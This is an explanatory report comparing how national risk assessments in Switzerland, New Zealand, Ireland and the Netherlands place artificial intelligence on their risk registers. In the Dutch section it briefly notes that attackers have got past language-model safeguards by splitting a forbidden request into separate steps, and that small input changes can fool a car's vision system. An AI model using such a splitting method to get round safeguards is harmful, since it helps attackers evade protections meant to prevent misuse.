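# How national risk assessments outside the UK and US rank artificial intelligence

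## What a national risk assessment is, and where AI can appear in one

A national risk assessment is a government's periodic analysis of events that could seriously harm the country, such as floods, pandemics, power failures and terrorist attacks. Officials usually judge each event by how probable it is and how much damage it would do. Many governments also keep a risk register, which lists each risk from the analysis as a separate entry. Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to place on such a list because it could cause an emergency by itself but could also make an existing danger, such as a cyber attack, more likely or more harmful.

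European governments began to write these assessments in the early 2000s, as their security policies widened from military defence to civil protection. *National Risk Assessments* (Lidén, 2021), an essay for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, dates the pioneering public versions, the British and the Dutch, to 2007 and 2008. The practice then spread, and the OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) compares twenty member countries. Most European versions follow the same international standard, under which analysts identify risks, analyse them, and then evaluate them by deciding which ones the country can accept. The titles vary more than the method. Some governments call the result a risk register and others a national threat assessment, so the title is not a reliable guide to what the document contains.

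### Purpose, authors and users

The main purpose of a national risk assessment is to help emergency planners decide what to plan for first. Finland's assessment covers relatively sudden incidents that would force the authorities to take exceptional measures or even ask other countries for help, according to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's overview, *National risk assessment*. An AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid might therefore qualify, but a gradual loss of jobs to AI would not.

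One central body normally assembles the assessment from the work of many others. Under the Estonian Government Office's *Methodology*, the Rescue Board analyses fires, the Foreign Intelligence Service analyses military threats and the Information System Authority analyses cyber threats. All 79 local governments report risks to the services they run, such as water supply and district heating. The Government Office combines these contributions, so a risk that no agency is responsible for may have nobody to submit it.

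The readers of national risk assessments are mostly ministries, emergency services and local authorities, though governments also publish versions for companies, voluntary organisations and households. Some assessments directly inform policy. According to Lidén, the Dutch government asked for its 2019 assessment specifically to help it prepare a new national security strategy.

### How an entry works: a power shortage

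The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis* (2026) covers 44 hazards, including an electricity shortage. A hazard is any source of harm, such as a drought, a faulty transformer or a saboteur. A threat is a hazard that involves intent, such as the saboteur. For each hazard, the office keeps a file with a definition, past examples, influencing factors, a scenario and a rating.

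The scenario is a described course of events, written so that experts can score it. Without one the score would mean little, since a "power shortage" could be an afternoon of rationing or a whole winter of it. The score also depends heavily on which scenario is chosen. Swiss experts score a version of "major intensity", whereas the Estonian Government Office uses the most likely crisis scenarios, which it describes as realistic and reasonably foreseeable. Experts in two countries could therefore hold the same view of a hazard and still give it different scores. The range of possible scenarios is even wider for AI, from a burst of forged videos before an election to the failure of a system on which hospitals and banks both depend.

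Likelihood is how probable the scenario is within a stated period. Estonia uses five grades, and a hazard can qualify for each by either of two tests. For example, a hazard is "likely" if it has a 41–60% chance of becoming a crisis within two years, or if officials expect the crisis in five to ten years. The two tests can give different results, because a hazard expected in eight years may have almost no chance of becoming a crisis in the next two. Anything expected more than twenty years from now counts as "improbable". Past frequency is a weak guide to deliberate acts, so some governments replace likelihood with plausibility, which scores a possible attacker's intent and ability and the feasibility of the act.

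Impact is the harm that the scenario would do, measured on several indicators. The European Commission's *Reporting Guidelines on Disaster Risk Management* (2019), its advice to governments on how to report their risks, has four groups of them:

- human impact, such as deaths, injuries and evacuations
- economic impact, in the national currency
- environmental impact, including damage to habitats
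- political and social impact, from disrupted schools and hospitals to the state's loss of its ability to govern

The first two are usually measured in numbers, and the last is usually graded only in words. This affects how AI is assessed, because harms such as a loss of trust in public information would fall mainly in the last group.

A risk matrix is a chart that plots likelihood against impact. On the Swiss matrix, the vertical axis shows how often experts expect a scenario to occur (once in so many years) and the horizontal axis shows the total damage in billions of francs, so the gravest risks are at the top right. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection ranks pandemics and power shortages as the country's top risks because both combine a high likelihood with heavy damage.

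### Three documents that are not national risk assessments

Intelligence and security services publish threat assessments, which describe hostile actors and their means. These usually have no common scale, and they leave out accidents, natural events and how well the country would cope. Lidén points out that a serious danger can still be a low risk where vulnerability is low and the capacity to respond is high. Threat assessments do overlap with national risk assessments, and they form one of the four parts of Estonia's. But a security service's warning about AI does not by itself put AI on the national register.

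A foresight report is a government study of possible futures, and it does not bind the people who plan for emergencies. But Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands also use a foresight method, horizon scanning, when they identify risks for their national assessments. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change.

An AI strategy is a government's plan for developing, using and regulating AI. It may discuss risk at length, but governments weigh the risks of AI against its benefits in a strategy, while in a risk assessment they have to weigh them against the risks of floods and pandemics.

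### Five ways of treating AI

AI can appear in the national risk assessment itself in five ways. The way it appears determines whether it can be given a score.

| Treatment | What the document contains | What can have a score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own entry | AI as a risk in its own right, for example a scenario in which a widely used AI system fails | AI |
| A named part of a wider technology entry | AI by name inside an entry on, say, new technologies or cyber attacks | The wider entry, with no separate figure for AI |
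| An amplifier | AI as a factor that makes other risks likelier or worse | The other risks |
| A trend in the outlook chapter | AI in a general account of how the country's circumstances are changing | Nothing |
| No mention | Nothing on AI | Nothing |

One document can combine several of these. For example, it might discuss AI in general terms in an outlook chapter and list it as an amplifier in an entry on disinformation.

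Officials can treat a danger as an amplifier of other risks and still take it seriously. They often treat climate change this way. The European Commission's *Second update on Preventing and managing disaster risk in Europe* (2025) reviews risk summaries from 32 governments. Sixteen countries cite climate change as a main driver of future and emerging risks, and its effects then appear in the entries on floods, droughts and wildfires. Norway and Poland also cite growing reliance on information technology as a driver. The weakness of this approach is that nobody can see how much of a risk's score comes from the amplifier.

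In the same review, the Commission sorts the countries' key risks into 21 categories, including cyber threats, terrorism and "extraterrestrial risks". None is AI, and the Commission found that no new category emerged from the latest summaries. This is limited evidence that the countries neglected AI, because the categories are broad and the Commission's own. Disinformation, for example, falls under political and geopolitical risks, so that category would include a country's concerns about AI-made disinformation.

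### What "rank" can mean

A country's ranking of AI can mean three different things. The most exact is a position in a risk matrix, which requires a scenario and two scores. Even then, a risk's rank depends on whether risks are ordered by damage alone or overall. In the Swiss analysis, armed conflict is among the most damaging risks but is not in the overall top five, where a mass influx of people seeking protection, power outages and drought follow the top two risks.

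"Rank" can also mean only that a risk appears on an unscored list. Officials thought the risk worth including, but the list doesn't show whether they fear it more than the other entries.

The third meaning is a place in an expert survey, which records what the respondents worry about. Expert surveys and government assessments can give very different answers about the same danger. Lidén contrasts the World Economic Forum's survey-based global risk report, which failed to highlight pandemics, with the assessments of the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which had all identified a pandemic as the most serious type of risk before COVID-19. This single case does not show that officials always do better than survey respondents.

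A risk's position on the matrix is not a measurement either. Lidén discusses a 2012 study of the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments by Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty. They objected that governments presented the results as objective when they rested on political decisions, limited information and scientific uncertainty.

Many countries publish no score that would show AI's rank. Some, such as Finland, describe their scenarios only in words. Most governments in the Commission's review include or refer to a risk matrix, but a matrix shows AI's position only if AI has its own entry.

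### The European Union's reporting duty

National risk assessments are a legal obligation in much of Europe. Under Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1313/2013/EU* (2013), the law behind the EU's disaster assistance scheme, member states must assess risks at national or regional level and send the Commission a summary focused on "key risks". In the current cycle, the first summaries were due by 31 December 2020 and new ones are due every three years, with an extra report whenever something important changes. For key risks that cross borders, and where appropriate for improbable ones with a high impact, governments must also describe their main prevention and preparedness measures. They may withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

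The scheme, called the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, includes the 27 EU members and ten other countries. Norway, Iceland, Turkey and Ukraine are among the ten, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks 25 years of disaster response after 900 global calls for help*. Switzerland is not a member, so the Swiss analysis was not done to meet this duty.

The law lets governments decide nearly all the content of their assessments. Article 6 does not list hazards that every country must assess, set a common scale or require governments to publish the full assessment. It does not mention AI, but governments can include it because the scheme covers "all kinds of natural and man-made disasters", including technological ones. The European Commission supplies a reporting template and prefers a five-by-five matrix, but the template is not binding, and each state defines its own key risks. The template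 includes emerging risks only "where appropriate". Governments need not report their evaluation of which risks are acceptable, a stage that the Commission regards as political.

Compliance is uneven. In the 2023 round, 32 of the 37 countries reported, some of them more than a year late, and the European Commission judged nearly a third of the summaries inadequate. Six countries made only minor changes and did not update their risk assessments. Malta confirmed all its 2015 findings. If a summary doesn't mention AI, officials may have considered it and left it out, or nobody may have reviewed the assessment. Readers can seldom tell which from the summary, because governments rarely explain there why they regard one risk as emerging and not another.

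The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal and replace the 2013 decision. The new law would add measures on risk assessment at EU level, according to the Council of the European Union's *Presidency progress report* (2026), and national delegates discussed a first compromise text on that part only on 10 June 2026. The Parliament has adopted its negotiating position but still has to agree the final law with the governments, according to The Brussels Times's *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises*. The 2013 decision applies in the meantime, and the next summaries are due by 31 December 2026 under its three-year cycle.

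## AI named on the register: New Zealand and Ireland

New Zealand and Ireland both name AI in a published list of national risks, but neither list gives it a score or rank. New Zealand's government uses its list to coordinate the agencies that manage each risk, while Ireland's government publishes its list mainly to start a political and public discussion.

### New Zealand's technology entry

New Zealand's National Risk Register covers 28 "National Risks", which are hazards and threats that could trigger a national crisis. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), which leads the country's system for managing such risks, publishes the register as a table. Each row has the name of a risk, a short description, the agency that coordinates work on it and a space for links to further information. The table has 25 rows, but one covers four kinds of infrastructure (water, telecommunications,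 transport and energy), which would explain the total of 28.

AI appears in the row called "Technological disruption due to adoption or misuse of emerging, critical and sensitive technologies". The description names AI first, followed by autonomous systems, biotechnologies and quantum technologies. Even a published score would therefore apply to the whole row, not to AI alone.

DPMC acknowledges that these technologies can benefit the economy, national security and wellbeing. It then gives examples of the harm they could do:

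- AI could automate cyberattacks, or generate and share disinformation.
- Advanced biotechnology could serve unspecified "malicious purposes".
- Quantum technology could break current encryption methods.
- Attackers could exploit next-generation communication networks to intercept or manipulate data.

There is no example for autonomous systems, although the entry lists them.

The title covers adoption as well as misuse. Adopting AI can cause harm that nobody intends, for example if many hospitals come to rely on the same AI system and it fails. But nearly all the examples, including both AI examples, describe misuse. Only a general statement that adoption and misuse "can pose national security and broader ethical concerns" might cover accidents.

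The entry's classification also suggests a focus on malicious acts. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks to New Zealand, report in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing; Credit to government officials* (2026) that the government divides the register into 14 hazards and 11 national security threats. They describe the threats as malicious and include disruption from AI among them. An accidental failure of a widely used AI system would therefore fit the entry's title, but not its examples or category.

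The entry also overlaps with others. If criminals used AI to automate an attack on an electricity company, it could fall under the technology entry, the entry on major cyber incidents or the one on critical infrastructure. AI-made disinformation from a foreign state could fall under foreign interference, whose description includes "foreign information manipulation". Neither the cyber entry nor the foreign interference entry mentions AI. DPMC coordinates the technology and foreign interference entries and shares the cyber entry with the Government Communications Security Bureau, an intelligence agency. This makes it less likely that each department would leave an AI risk to another, but an outsider can't tell which entry officials would use to plan for that risk.

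### When AI joined the list

AI is a recent addition to New Zealand's register. The version that the Cabinet Office carried in May 2024 had 42 risks in five groups, and none mentioned AI or emerging technologies. The "technological hazards" group consisted of older dangers such as oil spills, radiological incidents, transport accidents and the loss of satellite navigation.

The 2025 edition already included the entry. Boyd and Wilson report that the government attached that edition to a long-term briefing on resilience to hazards, which a parliamentary committee examined in February 2026. Officials must therefore have added AI after May 2024 and before the briefing reached Parliament. Boyd and Wilson's summary of the risk, disruption from new technologies like AI and biotechnology, is close to the present text, so there is no sign of a major rewording since.

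Officials added AI while shortening the list from 42 entries to 28. Biodiversity loss, corruption, food safety incidents and major oil spills had their own entries in 2024 and no longer do. The addition is more significant than it would be on a growing list, because officials were apparently trying to keep only the risks that most need national attention. But they also merged some entries, such as floods and severe weather, so the drop in entries overstates how much they cut.

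Other entries relevant to AI also changed. The current description of foreign interference mentions the manipulation of information, which the 2024 version did not. The description of a major cyber incident is now shorter, and neither version mentions automation.

### What a place on the register brings

The clearest benefit of listing a risk is that a named agency becomes responsible for it. In 2024, the Cabinet Office page listed the coordinating agency for space weather and for satellite navigation failures as "To be confirmed", but the technology entry names DPMC. DPMC must lead "a whole-of-government strategic approach" to the risk, which in practice means getting ministries with different interests in AI to work from one plan.

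The choice of DPMC suggests officials see the technology entry mainly as a security matter, since the other risks it coordinates are terrorism, foreign interference and cyber incidents. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, which coordinates the telecommunications and energy risks, has no formal role in the entry. Alternatively, DPMC may have taken the entry simply because the technologies involve too many ministries for any one of them to cover it alone.

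A listing also brings the risk under the National Risk and Resilience Framework, the government's common approach to managing national risks. DPMC uses the framework to get agencies to act and to assure ministers that someone is actively managing each risk. Boards of departmental chief executives oversee the work. DPMC describes this as a way to direct limited resources where they will have the most impact, but listing a risk does not give it a published budget, target or deadline.

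The public version contains no likelihoods, impacts, scenarios or order of priority. The table lists natural hazards first, then economic and infrastructure failures, then security threats, so the technology entry's place in the seventeenth row is not a rank. That entry's field for further information is blank, whereas the earthquake entry links to advice from the emergency management agency. The fields for armed conflict and instability in the Pacific are also blank, so the omission is not unique to AI and does not prove that the government has no plan.

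More detailed assessments probably exist. In 2024 the coordinating agencies were responsible for "leading the assessment of risks", which implies that officials had assessed each risk or intended to. DPMC (2023) responded to an information request that asked for the title, date and security classification of every "risk profile" in the register. It is not public whether the technology entry has a profile with scores.

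### Criticism of the public list

Boyd and Wilson welcome the decision to attach the register to the briefing, because it lets the public see which risks the government has in mind. But they call the register "a list of bad things" and want it to include likelihoods, current plans and worked scenarios that show how one failure leads to another. They also propose publishing a list of measures that could reduce the risks, so that people can debate which ones to fund.

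Their most concrete example is fuel. New Zealand is remote and depends on imports, and in 2026 a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz threatened its fuel supply. The register mentioned this danger only in a phrase about "liquid fuel supplies" in the infrastructure entry, which did not show how long stocks would last or who would get fuel first. Similarly, the technology entry shows that officials worry about automated cyberattacks, but not whether they are preparing for an attack on one company or on many hospitals and banks at once.

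The briefing describes six risks in more depth, including pandemics, earthquakes and space weather, but deliberately leaves out national security threats. Officials classify the technology entry as a threat, so the briefing does not cover AI in the same depth. Boyd and Wilson accept that the omission is understandable for administrative reasons but consider it an analytical gap. They argue that the government should also study global catastrophes, including those that advanced AI might cause.

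The government has given good reasons for publishing a register, but they do not explain why it leaves out likelihood and impact. In 2024 it said the aim was "to support public access to current information on our national risks". DPMC now describes the register as a shared view that helps agencies see how risks interact, and cautions that no register can capture every major risk.

Secrecy is a plausible reason for withholding some scores. Officials use intelligence to judge what hostile actors want and can do, and a detailed score for an AI-enabled attack might reveal what officials know. This would not justify withholding scores for droughts or earthquakes, and the Swiss government publishes scores for both natural hazards and deliberate acts. In 2018, New Zealand's officials began a fuller National Risk Report on their own initiative, to provide information on nationally significant risks.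 It was still a draft when the department released it in December 2022, according to the covering letter in DPMC's *Release of the draft 2018 National Risk Report* (2023).

### What officials are doing about AI

New Zealand's most visible official action on AI risk in 2026 is cyber security advice on "frontier AI", the most advanced models available. It comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the Government Communications Security Bureau. NCSC's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* recommends familiar precautions, such as disconnecting systems from the internet where possible, dividing networks into segments and using more than one method to verify users. It also makes one recommendation specific to AI, that organisations check whether and how their software suppliers use AI to find vulnerabilities.

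Guidance for government agencies followed on 4 June. NCSC's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026) warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which attackers use AI to exploit known flaws, old systems and poor security habits faster and on a larger scale. Agencies should treat four actions as an immediate priority:

- check that they comply with existing security standards
- confirm which executive is accountable for the cyber risks of frontier AI
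- review the centre's guidance on frontier AI
- find and fix serious gaps that attackers with AI could exploit

The centre tells agencies that they do not need access to the most advanced models to protect themselves, because basic precautions remain the most effective defence. In effect, it assumes that AI gives defenders less time but leaves the attacks and defences mostly the same. The advice is reasonable for attacks that exploit a flaw with a known fix. It is less reassuring when an AI system finds a flaw before anyone has written a fix, although dividing networks and keeping backups would still limit the damage.

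On 23 June the centre joined its counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) in a public appeal to organisations. NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) says organisations should expect many more vulnerabilities and incidents. The centre also said it is using frontier models and working with their providers to understand the risks.

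This shows that officials take automated cyberattacks seriously, but not that the register prompted them to act. The centre adapted its June guidance from an Australian advisory, and it relies on security standards that already applied to agencies. The guidance also addresses only one of the two AI harms in the technology entry. It is not designed to deal with disinformation, let alone accidents that result from adopting AI.

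### Ireland's two assessments

Ireland has two documents called "National Risk Assessment", and only one is known to have a heading for AI. The OECD's *Country case study* compares them. The first, the *Overview of Strategic Risks*, comes from the Department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister). The second comes from an emergency planning task force chaired by the Minister for Defence.

| | Overview of Strategic Risks | National Risk Assessment for Ireland |
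|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Political and public discussion | Planning for national emergencies |
| Intended frequency | Every year | Every three years |
| Latest edition | Published September 2024 | Published March 2024 |
| Scores | None | Likelihood, impact and a confidence level for key risks |
| Responsibility for each risk | Not assigned | A lead government department |

The overview in the Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* lists 24 strategic risks in five groups. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is one of five technological risks and is separate from "Cybersecurity and Data". This makes AI more prominent than in New Zealand, where it appears only in the description. But the Irish heading also includes other technologies, so AI does not have an entry to itself.

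The heading was new in 2024. The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2023* had called the equivalent risk "Disruptive technology", but it already discussed AI. It warned that AI could reshape jobs, and that people could use it to create conspiracy theories and so cause political instability, as Ní Aodha reported for the PA news agency in *AI could displace jobs and undermine social cohesion, report warns*. The new heading made AI more visible, but it is weak evidence that officials had become more worried about it.

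Ireland differs from New Zealand in its concern about jobs. Employers could displace workers by adopting AI as its makers intended, without any attack or malfunction. Ireland can include this gradual harm because its overview covers the short, medium and long term and is not limited to emergencies. The two countries are closer on disinformation. Ireland's 2024 overview warned that foreign disinformation "poses a particular risk" at election time, according to the Irish Examiner's *Threats to Ireland have 'increased in significance'*.

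The 2024 overview lists AI first among the technological risks, but the order has no official meaning. The OECD explains that the government presents the risks together and leaves departments and other readers to set their own priorities. The overview also does not recommend how to manage the risks. Departments have no duty to act on the AI section, whereas in New Zealand DPMC at least has to coordinate a response.

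The government introduced the overview after the financial crisis of 2008–09 to guard against "group think", the tendency of officials to share the same assumptions and miss the same dangers. Each year a steering group from all departments drafts a list, reviews the literature and then asks the public what is missing. A list without scores suits this aim because it can include dangers that experts cannot yet quantify. But it also means that nobody has to decide whether AI deserves more attention than, say, housing or a pandemic, which are also on the list.

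### Could AI enter Ireland's scored assessment?

The defence-led assessment has 22 key risks, and the highest-rated are pandemics, infections that resist antimicrobial drugs, cyber attacks and disruption to critical supply chains, according to a ministerial statement in the records of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2024). The minister also mentioned two new risks, damage to undersea infrastructure and the disruptive use of drones. He did not mention AI, though a cyber attack could involve it. Ireland sends this assessment to the European Commission under the EU's reporting duty.

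AI could move from the overview to the scored assessment. The task force consults the overview for strategic risks that might develop into national emergencies, and monitors some of them as "emerging risks" without scoring them. The responsible departments report on these emerging risks and can recommend dropping a risk, continuing to monitor it or moving it into the formal assessment.

The OECD identifies two weaknesses in this process. Expert groups looked for emerging risks within their own fields, so they could miss a risk that spans several of them. Officials also defined emerging risks as those likely to appear in the medium to long term, although some can develop within days. The OECD does not apply these criticisms to AI, but both seem relevant. A faulty AI system could affect hospitals, banks and public administration at once, and an attacker could begin using a new model soon after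 its release.

The overview has since been delayed too. The government published no edition in 2025, the first gap since 2014 apart from disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026). The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, told parliament that the 2024 edition "remains valid today" and that his department aimed to produce the next one later in 2026. He offered no new assessment of AI. The scored assessment is also due for renewal in 2026 under the EU's three-year cycle.

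## AI as an amplifier of other threats: the Netherlands

The Dutch national risk assessment scores more than 60 scenarios, none of which is about AI itself. In December 2024, the country's two intelligence services and its counter-terrorism coordinator described AI as an amplifier of other dangers. The scores were almost three years old by then, so they do not reflect what the services found.

### The 2022 risk analysis

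The scores come from the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*, which the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts published in July 2022. The network has seven core members. Five are research bodies, including the national public health institute and Clingendael, an institute for international relations. The other two are the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) and the Military Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD). The National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism (NCTV) commissioned the assessment. The three bodies behind the 2024 analysis of AI were therefore all involved in the 2022 assessment, the AIVD and MIVD as authors and the NCTV as the client.

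The network measures the harm in each scenario against six national security interests:

- territorial security, which covers digital networks as well as land
- physical safety, including deaths, injuries and a lack of basic needs
- economic security
- ecological security, meaning lasting damage to nature
- social and political stability, including daily life and democratic institutions
- the international legal order and stability, including treaties and the stability of nearby states

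These interests break down into 18 criteria. For each scenario, experts rate the impact on every criterion that applies, and the network combines the ratings into one overall impact. The experts also estimate how likely the scenario is to happen within five years. Where a percentage makes little sense, they choose a verbal description, such as "concrete indications that the scenario could become reality". The impact and likelihood scales each have five steps, and most steps cover a tenfold range.

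| Impact | Deaths | Costs | Likelihood | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Under 10 | Under €50 million | Very unlikely | Under 0.05% |
| Substantial | 10–100 | Up to €500 million | Unlikely | 0.05–0.5% |
| Serious | 100–1,000 | Up to €5 billion | Somewhat likely | 0.5–5% |
| Very serious | 1,000–10,000 | Up to €50 billion | Likely | 5–50% |
| Catastrophic | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion | Very likely | 50–100% |

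Only two scenarios have a "catastrophic" overall impact: a flood from the sea, which the experts consider unlikely, and a pandemic somewhat worse than COVID-19, which they consider somewhat likely. The network also identifies nine scenarios as relatively high in both impact and likelihood: that same pandemic, a flu epidemic, heat and drought, wildfires, a Caribbean hurricane, problems with fossil fuel imports, trade disruption, an attack on a cloud computing provider and a Russian influence campaign. The network does not rank the nine and leaves the choice of priorities to the ministers who write the National Security Strategy.

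### Where AI appears in the 2022 analysis

The main report names AI in three places, each time without a score. The chapter on cyber threats lists "advanced AI-driven cyber-attacks" as a latent threat, alongside quantum computers that could break encryption. A later chapter on complexity repeats the example. Latent threats are slow developments that may become serious in 10 to 20 years, and the network describes them only in words. The Dutch original, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), calls them *sluimerende dreigingen*, or "slumbering threats".

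The third mention concerns the electricity grid. The network expects AI to help balance supply and demand as the country moves away from fossil fuels, and it warns that this could give cyber attackers new openings. It does not discuss what would happen if the AI made a mistake.

One scored scenario, the Russian influence campaign, does involve AI. Russia uses deepfakes (convincing video or sound forgeries made with AI) and other tools to inflame Dutch arguments about refugees and COVID-19. The experts rated this scenario "serious" and "very likely". But the score covers the whole campaign, which also includes displays of military force towards NATO, so it does not measure how much the deepfakes contribute. Elsewhere the network predicts that people without technical knowledge will soon be able to make convincing deepfakes.

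The network also describes other new technologies as developments that could worsen existing risks. It mentions weapon systems that shorten reaction times, the misuse of social media algorithms, hidden "backdoors" in foreign network equipment and large-scale interventions in the climate.

Timing explains much of this, since the experts met in January and February 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A horizon of 10 to 20 years for AI-driven cyberattacks now looks far too long, though it may have seemed reasonable at the time. By June 2026, New Zealand's cyber security centre was telling government agencies to prepare for such attacks as an immediate priority.

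A government strategy from June 2026 still cites the network's 2022 analysis as its framework, which suggests that the network had not replaced it by then. The network had published earlier assessments in 2016 and 2019, so a new one might have been expected in 2025.

The scores also stay fixed between editions. Russia invaded Ukraine just after the expert sessions, and the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts acknowledged that the invasion had made several scenarios more likely. It still did not change the scores, because that would have required new scenarios and new sessions. Progress in AI will therefore not change them either until the experts meet again.

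### The services' analysis of December 2024

The main Dutch official study of AI and national security is *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), by AIVD, MIVD and NCTV. The three bodies judge that AI will probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands, because it makes it simpler, faster and cheaper to do things that used to take expertise, time and money. Hackers, spies and terrorists who are already dangerous can therefore do more.

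They also hold that the danger comes from how somebody applies the technology and what that person intends, not from the technology itself. For example, one person can use a chatbot to summarise a research report, while another uses it to write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software.

The services use the method of a threat assessment but organise their findings by the six interests from the national risk assessment. They give no scores and say explicitly that they do not establish how great a threat AI is.

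**Territorial security.** AI can coordinate large numbers of drones as a swarm, which could overload a country's air defences. It can also help hackers. One who knows no Dutch can use a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to write faultless phishing emails in Dutch. Most companies build safeguards into their models, but attackers have bypassed them by splitting a forbidden request into separate steps. In 2024, however, the services could not clearly see AI's influence on actual cyberattacks. They also note that defenders use AI to detect unusual network traffic.

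**Physical safety.** The services saw no substantial threat yet, because most AI applications were digital and had little physical contact with people. They expected this to change as robots and self-driving cars became more common. Tiny changes to an AI system's visual input can make it misclassify an object, so a saboteur might cause a self-driving car to run a red light. The services also cited a test by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the language models of the time could not help people make biological weapons. Other researchers had used generative AI to design active proteins that do not exist in nature. The RAND result is from 2024 or earlier, so it is not good evidence about the models of 2026.

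**Economic security.** The concern is dependence on a few foreign AI suppliers, mostly American or Chinese. If Dutch companies and public services cannot work without a supplier's AI, the supplier can pressure the Dutch government, for example to accept weaker protection of personal data. Foreign governments can gain leverage too. Chinese intelligence services can compel Chinese companies to cooperate, which could expose Dutch business secrets. In the most extreme case, the Dutch intelligence services warn, a foreign government could sabotage critical infrastructure through the AI used in it.

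**Ecological security.** The services point to the electricity and cooling water that generative AI consumes. They find the effect hard to quantify because AI developers and chip makers are reluctant to disclose their figures. They know of nobody who deliberately uses AI to damage Dutch nature.

**Social and political stability.** AI can automate much of an influence campaign, from creating fake profiles to analysing online discussions and writing posts, so Russia no longer needs large numbers of human trolls. In July 2024 the two intelligence services and the Dutch police helped disrupt a Russian campaign that had used AI to generate fake profiles on X. The services think AI has probably increased the volume and reach of extremist propaganda, but they doubt that it leads more people to radicalise or commit violence, because what moves someone to act depends heavily on the individual.

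**The international legal order.** The United States and China are competing to lead in AI and to set its technical standards. The services expect China to offer other countries attractive AI technology and finance, and so win allies for its efforts to reshape international rules. They considered the United States ahead in generative AI at the time. In 2023, AI investment was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, and American export restrictions made it harder for Chinese firms to get advanced chips.

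The idea of an amplifier fits some of the six interests better than others. It fits phishing emails, drone swarms and fake profiles, because people were already carrying out these attacks and AI makes them easier. Dependence on foreign AI suppliers is different, since the Netherlands would not have that weakness without AI. AI's use of electricity and water involves no hostile actor, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger lies in people's intentions.

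### The services' conclusion and outlook

AIVD, MIVD and NCTV conclude that how much AI strengthens a threat depends on the threat and on how AI is applied. They do not say which threat it strengthens most. The closest they come to a ranking is to call physical safety largely unaffected for now and to describe military and cyber uses as already under way.

The services expect two developments to increase the danger. AI applications that now require specialists and large budgets will probably become cheap and easy to use, so more states, criminals and terrorists will be able to misuse them. AI will also become part of more products and services, giving attackers new weaknesses to exploit. The services reject the idea that AI will end humanity and report that most experts doubt whether human-level AI will ever exist. They expect AI's effect on national security over the next few years to depend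 mainly on deliberate misuse.

The conclusion also covers unintended harm. The services warn that organisations may build or use AI carelessly while its inner workings become harder to understand. The results could range from discriminatory decisions to the failure of vital processes such as the power supply. The services also ask what would happen if the whole of society depended on an AI system that did not work properly, but they leave the question open and describe no such failure in detail. In their outlook, they return to malicious users.

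### The case for the amplifier view

The strongest practical reason to treat AI as an amplifier is to avoid counting the same harm twice. Suppose the network added a scenario called "AI-made disinformation", in which a foreign state spreads deepfakes before an election. Much of the damage would already be counted in the Russian influence scenario. Readers of the risk matrix might then think the country faced two separate dangers of that size instead of one.

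Treating AI as an amplifier also leaves each risk with the people who understand it. Terrorism specialists can judge better than AI specialists whether more propaganda will lead to more attacks. The services' doubts about radicalisation are an example, because an analyst who looked only at the technology could easily have assumed that more propaganda meant more violence.

It would also be hard to find a single owner for AI. The services cite the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an advisory body, which considers AI too broad and varied for policymakers in one or a few ministries to manage. New Zealand has one coordinating agency for its technology entry, but that agency is the prime minister's department, which can bring other ministries together.

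Defenders of the amplifier view can add that emergency plans depend on what has broken, regardless of the tool used to break it. A hospital whose computers are locked by criminals needs backups and a way to treat patients using paper records, whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious software. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts applies the same reasoning to power failures. Neither of its two power failure scenarios involves a cyberattack, but it uses them to illustrate one because the impact would be largely the same whatever the cause.

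This argument is convincing for the response to a single incident, but weaker for prevention and for the size of the response. If AI lets a criminal group attack 40 hospitals instead of two in a week, each hospital can follow its existing plan, but the national pool of technicians who restore the systems may be too small. Similarly, the services warn that the volume of disinformation could make it harder to detect campaigns fully and in time, in which case a plan that depends on early detection would start too late.

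### What the view leaves out

Treating AI as an amplifier hides its effect in the scores of other risks, and this problem is especially marked in the Netherlands. The 2022 scores are old, but the steps on the Dutch scales are so wide that officials could believe AI strengthens nearly every threat and still publish almost the same matrix today. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 10% to 40%, the attack would still be "likely". If it raised the expected deaths from 150 to 600, the rating for deaths would still be "serious". The Russian influence campaign is already rated "very likely", the top of the scale, so AI could not raise its likelihood rating.

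The network gives climate change its own section, which traces its effects on floods, infectious diseases, food prices and social tensions. The energy transition, hybrid threats (coordinated hostile acts short of war) and tensions in society have similar sections. AI does not, although the services say it affects nearly as many threats. A separate section could make AI's role as an amplifier more visible.

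Double counting is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because the network does not add up the scores of different scenarios, so an overlap would not inflate any national total. A scenario that belongs to two themes can appear in the matrix for each, but only once in the overall matrix. The network does this with a ransomware attack on a telecommunications provider, which appears under both cyber threats and critical infrastructure. It could do the same with an AI scenario.

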